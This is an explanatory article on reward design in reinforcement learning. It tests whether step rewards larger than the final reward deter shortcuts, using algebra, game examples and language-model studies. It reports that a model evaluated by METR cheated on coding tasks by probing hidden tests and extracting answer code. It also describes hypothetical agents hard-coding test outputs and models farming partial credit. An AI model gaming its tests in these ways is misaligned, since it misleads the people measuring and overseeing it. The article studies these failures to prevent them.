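# Paying more for the steps than for the answer: step rewards as a remedy for shortcuts in AI training

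## The proposal and the arithmetic behind it

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule gives it points, and a training procedure adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. It first became famous through programs that played board games and video games. Companies now also use it to train language models to solve mathematics problems, write software and work through long tasks on their own.

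The points a program earns in training rarely match the designer's purpose exactly. A program can score highly while failing that purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. One form is the shortcut, in which the program obtains the reward for the final result without doing the work the designer intended. A proposed remedy is to reward the program for each sub-goal along the way, with those rewards adding up to more than the reward for the final result. The argument for this remedy rests on a short calculation that holds only under some conditions.

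### Policy, reward and return

A policy is the learner's rule for choosing its next action. In a video game, the policy turns the picture on the screen into a choice of button. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) apply these terms to language models in *Scaling of Search and Learning*. The state is the user's words and the model's own earlier output, and the policy is a probability distribution over what the model writes next. The designer decides whether one action is a single token (a word or a piece of one), one step of a solution, or the whole solution.

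After an action the learner may receive a reward, which is just a number. The return is the total reward of one attempt. Designers often count later rewards at a discount, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives five time steps later counts for 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. With γ = 1, timing makes no difference.

Training changes the policy to raise its average return. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used way to do this for language models. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of it. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a grader scores each one. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's spread. Answers above the average become more likely, and those below it less likely. Adding 100 points to every score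 would change nothing, because only the comparison within the group matters.

Many training runs for language models reward only the final result, a method called outcome supervision. An automatic check compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the submitted code against tests, and the result sets the reward (a "verifiable reward"). The check is easy to run, but it doesn't show which steps of an attempt deserve credit or blame for the result, a problem called credit assignment. The model also learns nothing from problems it never solves. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, a model with no chance of answering a prompt correctly never gains one, because training has no correct answers to reinforce.

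Rewarding steps is an obvious response to both difficulties, and designers have long done it to speed up learning. The proposal to reward the steps more than the result is instead meant to remove the incentive to take shortcuts.

### Why paying only for the result invites shortcuts

If the reward depends only on the result, two attempts with the same result get the same reward, however the learner got there. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, counts a correct answer reached through flawed steps as a false positive if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning. A grader that checks only the answer will make this error whenever flawed steps lead to a correct answer. So if guessing from a surface pattern, or copying an answer left in a file, succeeds more often than honest work, training will favour the guess or the copy. Discounting later rewards also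 favours shortcuts, because they usually finish sooner.

Experimental evidence suggests that training moves towards whatever earns reward most easily. In *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained six language models from five families under a rule that rewarded many answer formats. A model could alternate between written reasoning and answers any number of times, or give an answer with no reasoning. In every run, the model ended up giving only the answer. Accuracy was lower than for the same models under a rule that strictly required reasoning first in 21 of the 24 pairings of model and task. For Qwen-2.5 7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it was 85.5 percent, compared with 92.4 percent under the stricter rule.

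The same group tried to restore the harder behaviour by rewarding it more. They set up three layouts of increasing difficulty and made the reward for the hardest four times that for the easiest. They report in the abstract that the collapse persists despite the larger reward, but the result they describe in the body of the paper is milder. The models mastered the easiest layout first and made little progress on the others for the first 150 to 200 training steps, after which both harder layouts improved together. The larger reward did work, but late. All of these rewards were for the layout of the text, not for sound reasoning, so the experiment is evidence about a general tendency of the training methods and only indirectly about step rewards.

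A more recent case is the evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol published in June 2026 by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. It detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code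 that spelled out the expected answer.

The measurement depended heavily on how METR treated these runs. METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement.

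This test used a finished model, so it does not establish that outcome-only training caused the cheating. METR notes that prompts and the wording of task instructions also affect the cheating rate. The test does show that when a grader checks only results, its estimate of what a model can do legitimately can be off by a factor of more than twenty.

### The size rule

The proposal needs three quantities. A step reward is the payment for completing one sub-goal or one step of reasoning; people informally call it a breadcrumb. The final reward, B, is the payment for the end result, such as a correct answer or a won game. The step total, S, is the sum of all the step rewards that one complete, honest attempt can earn. The rule is then:

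S > B

A learner that jumps straight to the answer would lose more in step rewards than it would gain from the answer. The proposal is informal and has no named author, and no published paper appears to state it in this form.

Most published advice on reward design recommends the opposite. In *RDA* (2026), a language model writes reward functions for other learners and is instructed to give "a large, one-time terminal reward" for success, with sub-tasks as guidance along the way. *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (2021) uses nearly the reverse of the proposal's inequality. Its learner has to search rooms and unlock doors, and its reward program keeps the total reward for exploration no larger than the total for unlocking. Such rules address an old worry, for example that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game.

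Two designs with the same S can also train very differently, depending on how they distribute rewards among the steps. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) compared ways of rewarding 19 sub-goals on a long route. Rewards that rose as the learner approached the goal led to significantly faster learning than equal rewards at every sub-goal. Learning with equal rewards was slower even than learning with no sub-goal rewards.

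### Deriving the condition

The derivation that follows comes from no published source. It is ordinary expected-value bookkeeping.

Suppose the learner has two ways to attempt a task. Honest work completes every step, reaches the correct result with probability q_h, and carries an extra cost of c points. That cost stands for whatever the reward charges for the longer route, for instance a penalty on long answers; if nothing in the reward charges for effort, c is zero. The shortcut skips the steps and obtains the final reward with probability q_s. Leaving discounting aside, the expected returns are:

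honest work: q_h B + S − c

shortcut: q_s B

Honest work pays better when the first exceeds the second, which rearranges to:

S > (q_s − q_h)B + c

The term (q_s − q_h)B is the shortcut's lead in final reward. Both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so this lead cannot exceed B. When c = 0, S > B is therefore enough whatever the success rates are, which is where the size rule comes from. A designer seldom knows how well an undiscovered shortcut will work, but a step total just above B covers the worst case.

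With B = 10, q_s = 0.9, q_h = 0.5 and c = 0, the shortcut earns an average of 9 under outcome-only training and honest work earns 5, so training moves towards the shortcut. Rewarding five steps at 3 points each makes S = 15. Honest work then earns an average of 5 + 15 = 20, while the shortcut still earns 9.

In this example, the rule requires a larger step total than necessary. The shortcut leads by only 4 points, so five steps at 1 point each, a total of half the final reward, would put honest work ahead by 10 points to 9. The rule can also require too little. If the shortcut always works while honest work succeeds one time in ten and loses 6 points for the longer route, S has to exceed 9 + 6 = 15, so a step total of 12 fails even though it is larger than B.

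Discounting changes the totals, but outcome-only training still favors the shortcut and step rewards still favor honest work. With γ = 0.9, an immediate shortcut is worth 9 points under outcome-only training, while an honest answer that arrives after five steps is worth only about 3. The five step rewards come earlier than the answer, so discounting reduces them less. They keep about 12.3 of their 15 points, which brings the total for honest work to roughly 15.2.

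This reasoning fails when a learner can take the shortcut without skipping the steps. A learner might do all five steps properly and then take the shortcut at the end. For example, a coding agent could write a sensible plan, build each module, and then hard-code the outputs that the final tests expect. That attempt earns 15 + 9 = 24, against 20 for honest work throughout. Both totals include the same step rewards, so no value of S can make honest work pay more. The size rule therefore deters only shortcuts that require leaving steps out. It works best where completing the steps makes the honest finish nearly certain, because cheating at the end then gains little.

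The condition also compares the rewards for two kinds of attempt, which does not predict what training will find. In the layout experiment by Sanyal and colleagues, for example, a fourfold reward for the hardest layout took a couple of hundred training steps to have any visible effect.

The closest published test of the rule is small. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on GSM8K. They rewarded the share of written steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution, and combined this with a reward for the final answer in different proportions. Weights of 0.9 for the steps and 0.1 for the answer satisfy S > B by a wide margin.

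| Weight on steps | Weight on answer | Test accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30 |
| 0 | 1 | 53.75 |

Both step-heavy schemes produced more accurate models than rewarding the answer alone. The model trained only on steps was the most accurate, but it wrote the worst reasoning, sometimes duplicating steps or drifting off and coming back. On a sample of 45 questions, the share of reasoning traces that were logically well formed was 0.60 with the 0.9/0.1 mixture, 0.40 with the answer alone and 0.22 with the steps alone. The small reward for the answer in the mixture seems to have kept the steps in order.

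That is encouraging for S > B, but one half-billion-parameter model and 45 questions are limited evidence, and the untrained model scored 0.56 on the same measure of reasoning. The experiment also included no known shortcut. It shows that giving more reward for steps than for the answer can train a small model well when the step grader has a reference solution, but it doesn't show whether this deters a model that could earn more reward by cheating.

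### Adding grading errors

So far the grader has been perfect: every honest step earned its pay and a skipped step earned nothing. Real graders make mistakes in both directions, and a learner that takes a shortcut can still write something that looks like the steps. Let g be the rate at which the grader credits honest steps, and f the rate at which it credits faked ones. Pay for a step that was faked, trivial or wrong is false credit. The expected returns become q_h B + gS − c for honest work and q_s B + fS for the shortcut with fake steps attached, and honest work pays better when:

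(g − f)S > (q_s − q_h)B + c

The gap between the two rates is what matters. The next table holds B = 10, S = 15, q_s = 0.9, q_h = 0.5 and c = 0 fixed and varies only the grader.

| Grader | Honest work earns | Shortcut with faked steps earns |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect (g = 1, f = 0) | 20 | 9 |
| Good (g = 0.9, f = 0.2) | 18.5 | 12 |
| Weak (g = 0.8, f = 0.6) | 17 | 18 |
| Blind (g = 0.7, f = 0.7) | 15.5 | 19.5 |

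With the weak grader, the shortcut again earns more reward than the honest attempt, even though S is 50% larger than B. The designer could fix this by raising S above 20, twice the final reward. With the blind grader, raising S doesn't help, because the honest and fake attempts both receive every extra point of step reward. In general, if the shortcut earned more to begin with and f ≥ g, no step total works. If f > g, raising S increases the shortcut's advantage.

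Rad and colleagues derived a closely parallel condition for grading whole answers. They define J as the rate at which a grader accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. In their model of GRPO, incorrect answers die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below zero, while at zero training drifts. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with deliberately added grading errors, and accuracy switched from rising to falling as J crossed zero. If the shortcut has no lead and honest work has no other disadvantage, the condition for step rewards reduces to g > f, which is the same requirement that the grader do better than chance. If the shortcut does have a lead, the gap between g and f, or S, must be large enough to offset it.

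An average gap can also hide particular tasks on which the grader fails. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered test, with the analysis fixed in advance, of graders that were too lenient but still told right from wrong on average. As the theory predicts, errors did not multiply over training. Yet close to half of the leaked reward in one run went to programs with real bugs, and the leaks clustered on particular tasks that could have been identified beforehand. The same is likely to hold for g and f. A step grader with a comfortable gap between them overall may have none on one type of problem, and there the shortcut will keep earning reward. The rates may also change during training, since the learner keeps producing new kinds of attempt, including kinds of fake that are new to the grader.

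### When a wrong answer outranks a right one

The size rule has a second drawback, which arises even with flawless grading. In the worked example, an attempt with all five steps credited and a wrong answer earns 15, while a correct answer with no steps earns 10. Any values that satisfy the rule give the same ranking, because S > B means that the full set of steps earns more than the answer alone.

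Under GRPO, a group of four attempts at one problem might include all steps and a correct answer (25 points), all steps and a wrong answer (15), a correct answer alone (10), and a wrong answer alone (0). The average is 12.5, so training would make the second attempt more likely and the third less likely. The designer would want this if the bare correct answer came from a leaked answer key. But if the model used a faster solution, training would discourage good work and favour an attempt that showed every step but got the wrong answer.

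Some reward designs avoid this by giving the final answer priority over the steps. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for a single calculus problem whose answer is 117. The exact answer earns 1.0 whatever the steps look like, a known near miss of 118 earns 0.6, and only the remaining attempts receive a score for their steps. This also gives full reward to a shortcut that reaches 117. When a response has a correct answer and no steps, the grader cannot distinguish an answer copied from a leaked key from a fast solution, so the designer has to decide whether it is worse to reward the first or to deny full reward to the second.

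### Four questions for every case

Whether S > B helps on a given task depends on whether the inequality's assumptions hold for that task. Four questions help check this.

1. Can the learner repeat a step for more pay? S is the total for one complete, honest attempt. If a step pays every time, the learner's earnings have no such ceiling, and a boat in a racing game can do better by circling through the same bonuses than by finishing the course. Language models do a version of this. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* reports that they frequently "farm" partial credit by restating early steps, and its reward deducts 0.3 from looping attempts that miss the exact answer.

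2. Can the learner fake a step? This is the question of g and f. A game can verify from its own memory that the player holds a key, so f is close to zero. A line of reasoning is harder to verify, and if the grader is itself a trained model that scores each step (a process reward model), f depends on what that model fails to notice.

3. Can a legitimate route skip the steps? Every list of sub-goals encodes one idea of how to do the task. In the scheme of Palandye and colleagues a step earns credit only if it matches a calculation in the reference solution, so a valid solution by another method could earn little or nothing for its steps. The larger S is relative to B, the more a learner loses by finding a better way.

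4. Is finishing still worth the effort? Once the last step has paid out, only the final reward remains to be earned. With B = 10 and a one-in-two chance of success, the last stretch is worth 5 points. If that stretch costs the learner 6, or if it could spend the same time collecting more than 5 points in step rewards, the best-paid policy does all the steps and stops short of the result.

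## A boat race: step rewards that can be collected again and again

The boat that scores more by circling comes from CoastRunners, a video game that OpenAI used in 2016 to test learning programs. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. Most people, however, would say the aim is to finish the race quickly and, if possible, ahead of the other boats.

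Clark and Amodei assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. Instead, the agent they trained found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its path to arrive just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its scores were still 20 percent higher, on average, than human players' scores, and higher than any normal run of the course could reach.

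Each target here is a step reward, and S is the value of all the targets a boat can hit on one honest run. Clark and Amodei mention no reward for finishing, so B is zero or close to it. S > B therefore held, but it didn't keep the boat on course, because S limits only what an honest run can earn, and in the lagoon the boat's score was limited only by time. The boat really did hit every target that earned it points, so false credit was not the problem.

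Adding a reward for finishing would not necessarily have stopped the boat from circling. Suppose the reward is large and is the same whenever the boat crosses the line. Without discounting, the policy with the highest total reward is then to circle until there is just enough time left to finish, which collects both the step rewards and the finishing reward.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses CoastRunners as an example of bad reward shaping, which means adding rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. That label is a little loose, because the targets were part of the game's own score. But the paper is right that the rewards for targets made circling the best policy, meaning the one with the highest average return. The training method found that policy, whereas a weaker method might have missed the lagoon and produced a boat that looked better behaved.

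Clark and Amodei suggest three remedies besides more careful reward design. The agent could imitate recordings of people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could rate its attempts or share the controls, and very little of this feedback might have been enough. Or the agent could infer a "common sense" reward from many similar games, in most of which finishing matters. They don't report trying any of these on CoastRunners, and they see weaknesses in the last. If most racing games penalize leaving the road only lightly, the inferred reward might do the same in a setting where leaving the road is dangerous.

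### A smaller boat race, and a bicycle

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) includes a boat race in its set of small test worlds. Each world has a reward function, which the learner is trained on, and a separate performance function, which measures what the designers want. The boat moves on a ring of eight squares around a wall. Four squares have clockwise arrows. The boat earns 3 points when it enters an arrow square in the direction of the arrow, and it loses 1 point for every step.

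A boat going round the track enters an arrow square on every second step, and so does a boat that repeatedly steps onto one arrow square and backs off it. In the version for language-model agents in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), an attempt lasts 20 steps, so either boat can collect 10 × 3 − 20 = 10 points. Both receive their rewards at the same moments, so discounting can't separate them. A larger penalty per step can't either, because it affects both equally. According to *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), an agent trained on this reward alone discovers the back-and-forth movement. The agent can learn this exploit even though it earns no more than honest laps. The exploit is probably easier to learn, since it takes two moves rather than a full circuit.

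Researchers had run into the same problem in the 1990s with a simulated bicycle. Jette Randløv, then a doctoral student at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, describes the first stage of the work in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (1998) ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each time step, the agent received the bicycle's lean, how fast the lean was changing, and the position and speed of the handlebars. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight. The only reward signal was a penalty for falling over. After an average of about 500 falls, the agent could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

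Riding to a particular place was harder, because the agent had to balance and navigate at the same time. For this second task, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used shaping in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account of the first attempts, in which the agent earned reward whenever it headed for the goal and lost nothing when it headed the other way. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, and Randløv and Alstrøm conceded that "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

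Suppose the bicycle earns one point for every metre it moves closer to a distant goal and loses none for moving away. In one lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets about 60 metres closer and then returns to where it started. It earns about 60 points for the lap and can earn them again by repeating it.

### What a repeatable reward is worth

Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, give a stripped-down version of the trap. The goal pays 10 points and ends the attempt. One square on the way pays 100 points on every arrival, and bumping into a wall there counts as arriving again. The discount γ is 0.9. An agent that stays on that square forever earns:

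100 + 0.9 × 100 + 0.81 × 100 + … = 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000

Moving on to the goal earns 10, so the agent never leaves. Zhai and colleagues found this using value iteration, a procedure that repeatedly recalculates each square's value from those of its neighbors. The resulting policy keeps the agent where it is, no matter how many rounds they run.

An honest attempt passes through the paying square once, so S is 100 and B is 10. The size rule holds ten times over, and the surplus only makes the trap harder to leave. In general, a repeatable reward of x points per time step is worth x/(1 − γ) to an agent that stays. Leaving for a goal one move away pays better only if:

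x < (1 − γ)B

With B = 10 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 1 point. Five repeatable steps below that limit would total less than 5 points, half of what the size rule requires. With γ = 0.99, the limit falls to 0.1 points. Zhai and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep rewards small relative to the final reward when the learner can collect them repeatedly. Even a small repeatable reward can do harm. When they gave a Pac-Man agent one point for every move it survived, it mostly dodged the ghost and rarely won.

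So the size rule makes the problem worse when steps can be repeated. The designer can either shrink the step rewards, which abandons the rule, or stop rewarding repeated steps.

### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

The obvious fix for the bicycle is to subtract as much reward for each metre lost as the agent receives for each metre gained, so that a lap earns no net reward. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turned this idea into a general method called potential-based shaping.

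The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which would normally be higher the closer the state is to success. On a move from state s to state s′ the learner receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A move to a more promising state usually earns a positive bonus, and a move back costs something. To see what the bonuses add up to, take an attempt of three moves through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The second bonus arrives one time step after the first and counts at γ, and the third counts at γ²:

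[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). What remains is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). A sum that collapses like this is said to telescope. An attempt of any length T leaves only the two ends:

total bonus = γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start)

If the designer sets Φ to 0 wherever an attempt can end, the total is −Φ(start). Every complete attempt from the same start receives this same amount, whatever its route or length. (An attempt that never ends has the same total if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γᵀ shrinks towards zero.) Adding the same constant to every return can't change their order, so the best policy without the bonus is still the best with it. As Klassen points out, the shift is the same for every policy, so the rest of the ranking doesn't change either.

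An example adapted from Klassen's slides shows the difference from a naive bonus. Four positions lie in a row, with the goal to the right of the last. The agent starts at the leftmost position. It loses 1 point for each move between positions and earns 100 for moving into the goal, with no discounting.

To speed up learning, the designer might award 3 points for each move to the right between positions. Or the designer could assign the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 0. Each move to the right would still add 3 points, but each move to the left would subtract 3, and the last move into the goal would subtract 9. The table compares going straight to the goal with first shuttling between the two left-hand positions.

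| Route | No bonus | 3 points per move right | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 97 |
| One shuttle first | 95 | 107 | 95 |
| Ten shuttles first | 77 | 116 | 77 |
| A hundred shuttles first | −103 | 206 | −103 |

Under the naive bonus, each shuttle earns the agent a point, so it does best by never finishing. With the potential-based bonus, the agent loses 2 points per shuttle, just as it did without any bonus. The 9 points deducted at the goal cancel the three bonuses of 3 that the agent collected on the way.

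The γ in the formula matters when later rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.9, moving right from the left-hand end earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Moving back loses 3 one time step later, which is discounted to 2.7, so the two moves cancel. With the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), moving right would earn 3 and moving back would still lose a discounted 2.7, leaving a net gain of 0.3 on every shuttle.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward, other than adding a potential-based bonus or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer can assume more about the task. They traced several well-known shaping "bugs" to bonuses that were not potential-based.

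### Why the guarantee doesn't help against shortcuts

According to the theorem, potential-based bonuses don't change which policy is best under the reward as written, so a shortcut that was best without them is still best with them. If the best policy does the task as intended but is hard to find, the bonuses can guide the learner towards it without letting the learner gain by collecting them over and over.

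The effect is easy to miss, because potential-based bonuses can look just like breadcrumbs. Klassen describes a grid from the paper by Ng and colleagues in which the agent has to pick up four flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential is:

Φ(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t

Here n is the number of flags collected so far and t is a rough estimate of the number of steps to the goal. If t is 25 and there is no discounting, the potential starts at −22.5, rises by 5 with each flag, and rises by a final 2.5 at the goal. The agent therefore appears to earn 5 points per flag. But if a hole in the wall led from the start straight to the goal, an agent that went through it would move from −22.5 to 0 in a single step and earn all 22.5 points without collecting any flags.

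The same happens with the earlier figures of B = 10, a shortcut that succeeds nine times in ten, and honest work that succeeds half the time. If the potential rises by 3 with each of five completed steps and returns to 0 at the end, honest work gains 15 points along the way and then loses them, so it still averages 5 against the shortcut's 9. Larger potentials would increase the gain and the loss by the same amount.

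To make honest work score higher than the shortcut, the designer must let it keep more than 4 bonus points that the shortcut doesn't get. Such a bonus changes which policy is best, as the proposal intends, so by the theorem it can't be potential-based. The designer therefore can't have both the remedy and the guarantee.

Nobody wanted to preserve the old best policy, which was a shortcut. So by giving up the guarantee, the designer loses only the assurance that the bonus has not introduced a new, unwanted best policy, such as circling in a lagoon, and now has to rule that out by other means.

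But training doesn't always reach the best policy. Potential-based bonuses might teach a learner honest work so quickly that it never finds the shortcut. That would be luck, since the shortcut would still earn more reward once the learner found it. If GRPO compares only total scores within a group, the bonuses can't help even in this way, because they add the same amount to every attempt's score.

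### Repairs that remain

One fix keeps the penalty for going backwards but doesn't follow the full theorem on potential-based rewards. The gridworld boat race needs this because a lap ends where it began, so a potential-based bonus would give no net reward for completing it. The performance score in that world rewards every clockwise move and penalises every counter-clockwise one, so stepping back and forth nets zero while laps keep adding to the score. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* reports training ten agents on this score instead of the arrow rewards, and credits the change with making them well behaved. This is a very easy case, because the score measures exactly what the designers want and the forward direction is always known in the simulator.

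The penalty for a step backwards should equal the reward for the matching step forwards. If it is smaller, the learner can again gain points by going in loops, as happened with the bicycle, where the penalty was zero. If it is larger, the learner loses points overall whenever a legitimate route requires it to back up.

Without discounting, the telescoped sum gives a total bonus of Φ(end) − Φ(start), and the guarantee depends on Φ being equal at every ending. A designer can instead deliberately make it unequal. Suppose the final potential is 15 for an attempt that ends with all five steps completed, and 0 for one that ends by a shortcut with no steps completed. Loops still earn nothing, because each step back removes the points that the step forward added. But honest work now keeps its 15 points and averages 20, while the shortcut averages 9. This changes the best policy, so the guarantee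 no longer holds. The designer can still look for problems by checking the final states, because the bonus can favour one attempt over another only through the state in which each one ends.

If the learner can't undo a completed step, it never receives the penalty for going backwards, and this arrangement amounts to rewarding each sub-goal once, which is the simplest repair. Zhai and colleagues build their main results on what they call one-way states, which the learner can enter at most once in an attempt. Picking up a key is an example, if the learner can't drop it again. Many sub-goals can be repeated, so the designer has to keep a record of what the learner has already collected. The learner should be able to see that record. Otherwise the same square earns it 100 points on one visit and nothing on the next, for no reason it can detect. The flag grid handles this by making the collected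 flags part of the state.

Giving the step reward only once removes the trap in the example by Zhai and colleagues, even though S is still ten times B. The agent gets 100 points when it first reaches the square and nothing on later visits, so it then does best to go on to the goal for 10 more. In CoastRunners, the boat could collect only three rewards in the lagoon, and any further points would lie along the course. It would still need a reward for crossing the finishing line, because there would be no points to collect after the last target.

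## Pac-Man and grid worlds: how large a one-time step reward can be

Rewarding each step only once gives the designer more freedom to make the rewards large. Pac-Man makes it easy to see how much more. The player moves through a maze, wins by eating every food pellet and loses if a ghost catches him. Each pellet disappears when he eats it, so it can be rewarded only once.

Zhai and colleagues trained agents on a Pac-Man level with one ghost, which always took the shortest path towards Pac-Man. They used Q-learning, in which the agent estimates the return from each action in each state and updates these estimates as it plays. Agents received 10 points for winning a game and lost 10 for losing one. The other rewards varied, and the table gives the percentage of 1,000 test games that the agents won.

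| Points per pellet | Points per move survived | After 500 training episodes | After 1,000 | After 1,500 | After 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 89.5 | 96.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 33.0 | 78.0 | 92.6 | 98.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 57.8 | 93.6 | 95.7 | 97.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 12.9 |

Pellet rewards made a large difference after 1,000 episodes but little after 2,500. The final gap between 98.4 and 97.9 percent is too small to be meaningful over 1,000 games. So the pellet rewards mainly sped up learning that the reward for winning would have produced anyway.

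A pellet and a win are each worth 10 points, so S > B on any level with at least two pellets. This did no harm, because Pac-Man has to eat every pellet to win, and a policy that collects all the step rewards therefore wins too. The last pellet is also worth going for, since eating it earns 10 points plus 10 for the win, while getting caught first loses 10. The fourth scheme, which includes the survival reward mentioned earlier, reached a win rate of only 12.9 percent.

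The experiment supports large step rewards as a teaching aid, but it can't show whether they deter shortcuts, because the player must eat every pellet to win and so has no shortcut to take.

### Planning only as far as the next sub-goal

Zhai and colleagues explain the faster learning with a simplified model in which the outcome of every action is certain. Their planner uses value iteration and starts with a value of zero for every state. Suppose the only reward is 10 points for reaching the goal, and γ = 0.9. After one round of updates, the states one move from the goal have a value of 10. After two rounds, the states two moves away have a value of 9. The information spreads one move per round, so a planner that starts eight moves from the goal needs eight rounds before it can use its values to choose a direction.

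If two rewarded sub-goals divide the route into stretches of at most three moves, then after three rounds every state on the route has a value that points towards the next sub-goal or the goal. The agent can follow these values from one sub-goal to the next, even though no information about the goal has yet reached the start. The number of rounds needed is now the length of the longest stretch instead of the distance to the goal.

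This works because the sub-goals are one-way states. Otherwise the agent might turn back to the sub-goal it had just left.

In the simplest setting, called single-path, every route to the goal passes all the sub-goals in the same order. Zhai and colleagues prove that the agent still finds the shortest route however large the step rewards are, even if S is a hundred times B. Every complete attempt collects the same rewards in the same order, so the agent can improve its return only by collecting them sooner.

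That is reassuring about large step rewards, but the proof only covers tasks where the designer already knows that the agent can't skip a step. A shortcut that skips sub-goals breaks that assumption.

Step rewards also sped up learning by trial and error. In a maze with a single route, agents received 10 points for reaching the goal and 1 for each marked square on the way. After 36 training episodes, all 100 separately trained agents reached the goal, compared with 10 of 100 without the step rewards. In a second maze, where agents had to collect keys and unlock doors, all 100 reached the goal after 80 episodes with step rewards, compared with 10 without them. Three methods that train neural networks showed similar gains.

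### When routes pass different sub-goals

Many tasks allow several routes, each with its own sub-goals. Let B_I be the reward for each sub-goal, and let h be the smallest number of moves between one sub-goal and the next, or between a sub-goal and the goal. Zhai and colleagues conclude that in this multi-path setting, an agent that can't yet reach the goal directly will head for the nearest sub-goal when the final reward is not much larger than B_I.

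The exact condition contains an error in the final preprint of the paper, which gives two ranges:

B/B_I < 1/(1 − γʰ), if γ + γʰ ≤ 1

1/(1 − γʰ) < B/B_I < (1 − γ)/γ¹⁺ʰ, if γ + γʰ > 1

No ratio can satisfy the second line. Multiplying out shows that its lower limit is below its upper limit only when γ + γʰ is less than 1, which is the opposite of the line's condition. With γ = 0.9 and h = 3, for example, B/B_I would have to be both above 3.69 and below 0.15.

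The proof seems to have one inequality the wrong way round. Its remaining steps hold when γ + γʰ < 1, and the two ranges then join into a single condition:

B < B_I × (1 − γ)/γ¹⁺ʰ

With γ = 0.9, this covers only sub-goals at least 22 moves apart. The final reward can be up to 1.13 times each step reward at 22 moves, 2.6 times at 30 moves, and 7.5 times at 40 moves.

With sub-goals 22 moves apart and B = 10, each sub-goal must therefore be worth about 8.9 points, so any two outweigh the final reward. This condition is the closest the published theory comes to the size rule, but its purpose is to keep a planner heading for the nearest sub-goal, so that it needs few rounds of updates. If the sub-goals were 40 moves apart, five of them could be worth 1.4 points each, a total of 7, which would meet the condition but break the size rule.

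The condition is also only sufficient. Zhai and colleagues point out that agents can succeed well outside it, and their own experiments show this.

### A longer route that pays better

Large step rewards can lead the agent to miss the shortest route. Zhai and colleagues tested this in a maze with three routes to the goal, all blocked by locked doors. The agent received 2 points for picking up a key or opening a door. The shortest route took 12 steps and had the fewest doors, while the longest had at least three. The final reward was 10 points in one version and 1,000 in the other, with γ = 0.9 in both. The table gives the number of successful agents out of 100 and their average number of steps.

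| Training episodes | B = 10: successes | B = 10: steps | B = 1,000: successes | B = 1,000: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64 | 95.5 | 71 | 84.4 |
| 150 | 99 | 24.7 | 100 | 22.5 |
| 750 | 100 | 22.9 | 100 | 19.4 |
| 1,550 | 100 | 23.4 | 100 | 13.0 |
| 3,150 | 100 | 24.0 | 100 | 12.2 |

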